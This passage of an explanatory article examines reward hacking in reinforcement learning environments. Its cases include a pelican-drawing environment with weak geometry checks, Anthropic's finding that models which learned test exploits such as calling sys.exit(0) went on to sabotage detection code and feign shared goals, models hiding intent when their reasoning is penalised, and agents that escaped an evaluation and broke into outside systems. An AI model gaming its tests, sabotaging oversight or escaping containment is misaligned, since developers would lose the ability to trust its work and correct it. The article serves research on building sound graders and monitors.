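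One planted task is also too few to catch a rare trick. In a run like Yao and colleagues', a trick that the policy uses once in 1,000 rollouts has only about a 3% chance of appearing on any one task. With a hundred planted tasks, the trick would appear at least once about 95% of the time, if it works on those tasks.

### A bicycle without a pelican

OpenEnv is an open-source interface that connects environments to training software. Hugging Face's *Pelican SVG Environment* describes an OpenEnv experiment in which a model writes code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, without seeing the result. A filter first rejects invalid files and known cheats, such as embedding a finished picture or writing "a pelican riding a bicycle" on the canvas. Seven geometric checks then cover the wheels, the frame and the rider. When the optional vision judge is switched on, it counts for 65% of the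 score and the geometry for 35%.

The builders trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and scored 24 new drawings before and after each run, always with the judge on. The training reward rose in every run.

| Measure | Untrained | Two runs without the judge | One run with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry score | 0.374 | 0.619 and 0.643 | 0.321 |
| Judge's score | 0.005 | 0.008 and 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Drawings rejected by the filter, of 24 | 3 to 13 | 1 and 2 | 11 |

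Without the judge, the model learned to write valid files and draw bicycle-like shapes, but not to draw a bird. Two equal circles at the same height, a bar between them and any blob above them pass all seven checks, and drawing these was the easiest way to raise the score. Hugging Face points out that the model did exactly what it was rewarded for and wasn't subverting its objective. The drawings still count as reward hacking in the sense used here, because they earned reward without showing a pelican.

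Turning on the judge didn't help because the policy almost never got any reward from it. The judge rated none of the 48 drawings from before and after one run as showing anything riding. Because nearly all its scores were zero, adding it mainly reduced the weight of the geometry score, the only part of the reward the model could learn from. The same judge gave 138 of 139 drawings by frontier models a score above zero. Hugging Face therefore advises developers to measure how often a judge gives the starting model any reward before they pay for training.

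The geometry checks also had faults. One took the largest round shape as a wheel, so it ignored the real wheels when the rider was drawn bigger than them. Another missed a wheel that the code defined once and placed twice. Fixing the second fault raised the geometry score of one drawing, a capybara on a unicycle, from 0.333 to 1. Both faults were obvious from looking at the low-scoring drawings, but not from the averages.

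Checking whether the judge scored consistently would not have revealed its errors either. Eight gradings of one drawing gave identical scores, but in another comparison two different judges gave the same drawing 0.639 and 0.875. In *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), the project's maintainers conclude that developers should inspect the outputs as well as the reward curve.

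### Zeros that had nothing to do with the work

One of those maintainers, Sergio Paniego, trained a model to write programs that paint watercolour flowers, with two other models scoring the results. In Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026), he reports that when a painting took too long to render, or a scoring model didn't respond, the software recorded a reward of 0, as it would for a very bad painting. This affected about 1.5% of rollouts overall and 5.2% in the worst run. If the failures were independent, about 11% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one failure overall, and about 35% would in the worst run. Paniego now excludes the failed rollouts from their groups.

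The zeros he describes as noise may not have been random. Rendering took between 69 and 96 seconds, and the limit was 90. If elaborate paintings take longer to render, they were more likely to score 0, and the policy could have learned to paint simpler ones.

If software gave the geometry checks full weight whenever the judge failed, a policy could raise its score by making the judge fail. The pelican environment avoids this by leaving the judge's part of the score at zero and marking the attempt so that the training software can drop it.

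Paniego's account also shows that a developer can easily blame the wrong component. His reward curve stayed flat for a long time, and he suspected the reward. He replaced the reference paintings, removed noise from the rendering and switched off one of the judges, but nothing changed. The run that worked used different training settings, including a higher learning rate. He also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because one rejected painting could shrink the advantages of all the others. If he had changed the reward and the settings together, he might have credited the reward for the improvement.

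Builders rarely describe their design mistakes. An exception is Hugging Face's *How to turn a game into an RL environment* (2026), in which a team that trained a model to play a geography game says that most of its design decisions "were wrong the first time".

### When hacking spreads beyond the tests

The accounts so far concern work that the policy fails to learn, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported what else a model may learn when it hacks real training environments. They chose coding environments from the company's production training that they knew a policy could cheat. For example, a program can call `sys.exit(0)`, which stops the tests early with the exit code that normally signals success.

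They wanted a model that would sometimes try such tricks, so they continued training a pretrained model on 99% ordinary text and 1% invented documents describing the tricks. After this step, the model hacked in fewer than 1% of rollouts, and its scores on tests of harmful behaviour were not significantly worse than before. Reinforcement learning in the vulnerable environments then made hacking common.

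The model also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests, in ways that no environment had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

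Three mitigations worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. According to the researchers, the model then no longer associates hacking with disobeying its developers, so hacking doesn't lead to other bad behaviour. Inoculation prompting reduced the later misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of rollouts.

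Inoculation prompting therefore doesn't repair a grader. A policy that exits the tests early in nearly every rollout isn't learning to program, even if it behaves well elsewhere. The method is best suited to grader faults the developer hasn't found yet.

This study is stronger evidence of cause than the other accounts, because the researchers compared runs with and without each mitigation. It provides little evidence about frequency, because they selected environments whose graders had real faults and taught the model the tricks in advance.

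### Graders that don't read the reasoning

OpenAI writes that in goal-oriented reinforcement learning, an AI usually evaluates the model's actions. Chinese developers also automate building the environments. DeepSeek has described its own environment pipeline, and according to the software vendor MindStudio, Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, uses agents to generate training environments.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that both agents and people review training data, and that developers tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit an environment. They also recommend that automated graders not see the model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting.

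OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" does not stop most of the misbehaviour and makes them hide their intent. Excluding the reasoning from grading avoids penalising such thoughts, but it seems to discard good evidence. In the Terminal-Bench rollout where the policy replaced deleted documents with placeholders, its reasoning about what the evaluation would check was the clearest sign of the problem.

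This can happen because GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group cheat, and a judge withholds the reward from the six whose reasoning mentions the plan. The other two get an advantage of +1.73 each, while the six get −0.58, so the update makes the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it. If the judge never sees the reasoning and misses the cheating, all eight earn the same reward and the group produces no update. This doesn't reduce the cheating, but a separate monitor that doesn't affect the reward can still find it in the reasoning.

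OpenAI already had a policy against grading models' reasoning when a new automated check found that graders had read it in some training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with it. It also notes that Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models. These disclosures are unusually useful because they give outsiders a specific error and, in Anthropic's case, how often it happened.

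Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* extends the concern to actions, since selecting against the reward hacking that a developer notices may leave the hacking that is harder to notice. This risk applies to OpenAI's own advice to penalise exploits. By the earlier theory, a grader that misses each kind of exploit 10% of the time would discourage them all once the average reward is above 0.1, but a grader that catches nine kinds and always misses the tenth would keep rewarding the tenth.

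### Stronger models and their graders

OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that agents found more complex and less detectable hacks as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, though the paper calls this anecdotal. In a separate study of o3 and newer models, OpenAI found that the models reasoned more about "meta" aspects of a scenario as capabilities training progressed, across a range of environments. More reasoning of this kind could help a model work out how a grader behaves, but it isn't by itself evidence of cheating.

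The best-known incident happened during an evaluation rather than training. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity exam, then broke into systems at Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked.

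OpenAI then extended its monitoring and said it was working to reduce reward hacking in training. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now considers training frontier models responsible only if they have no live internet access. Removing access limits the damage a policy can do while pursuing a reward, but a grader in an offline environment can still reward the wrong thing.

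Outside tests can measure how often models reward hack, at least for finished models, while incident reports can't. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety risks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%. The rate was 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. A low rate could come from better training graders, later safety training or hacks that the tests don't detect, so the ranking doesn't show which developers have sound environments.
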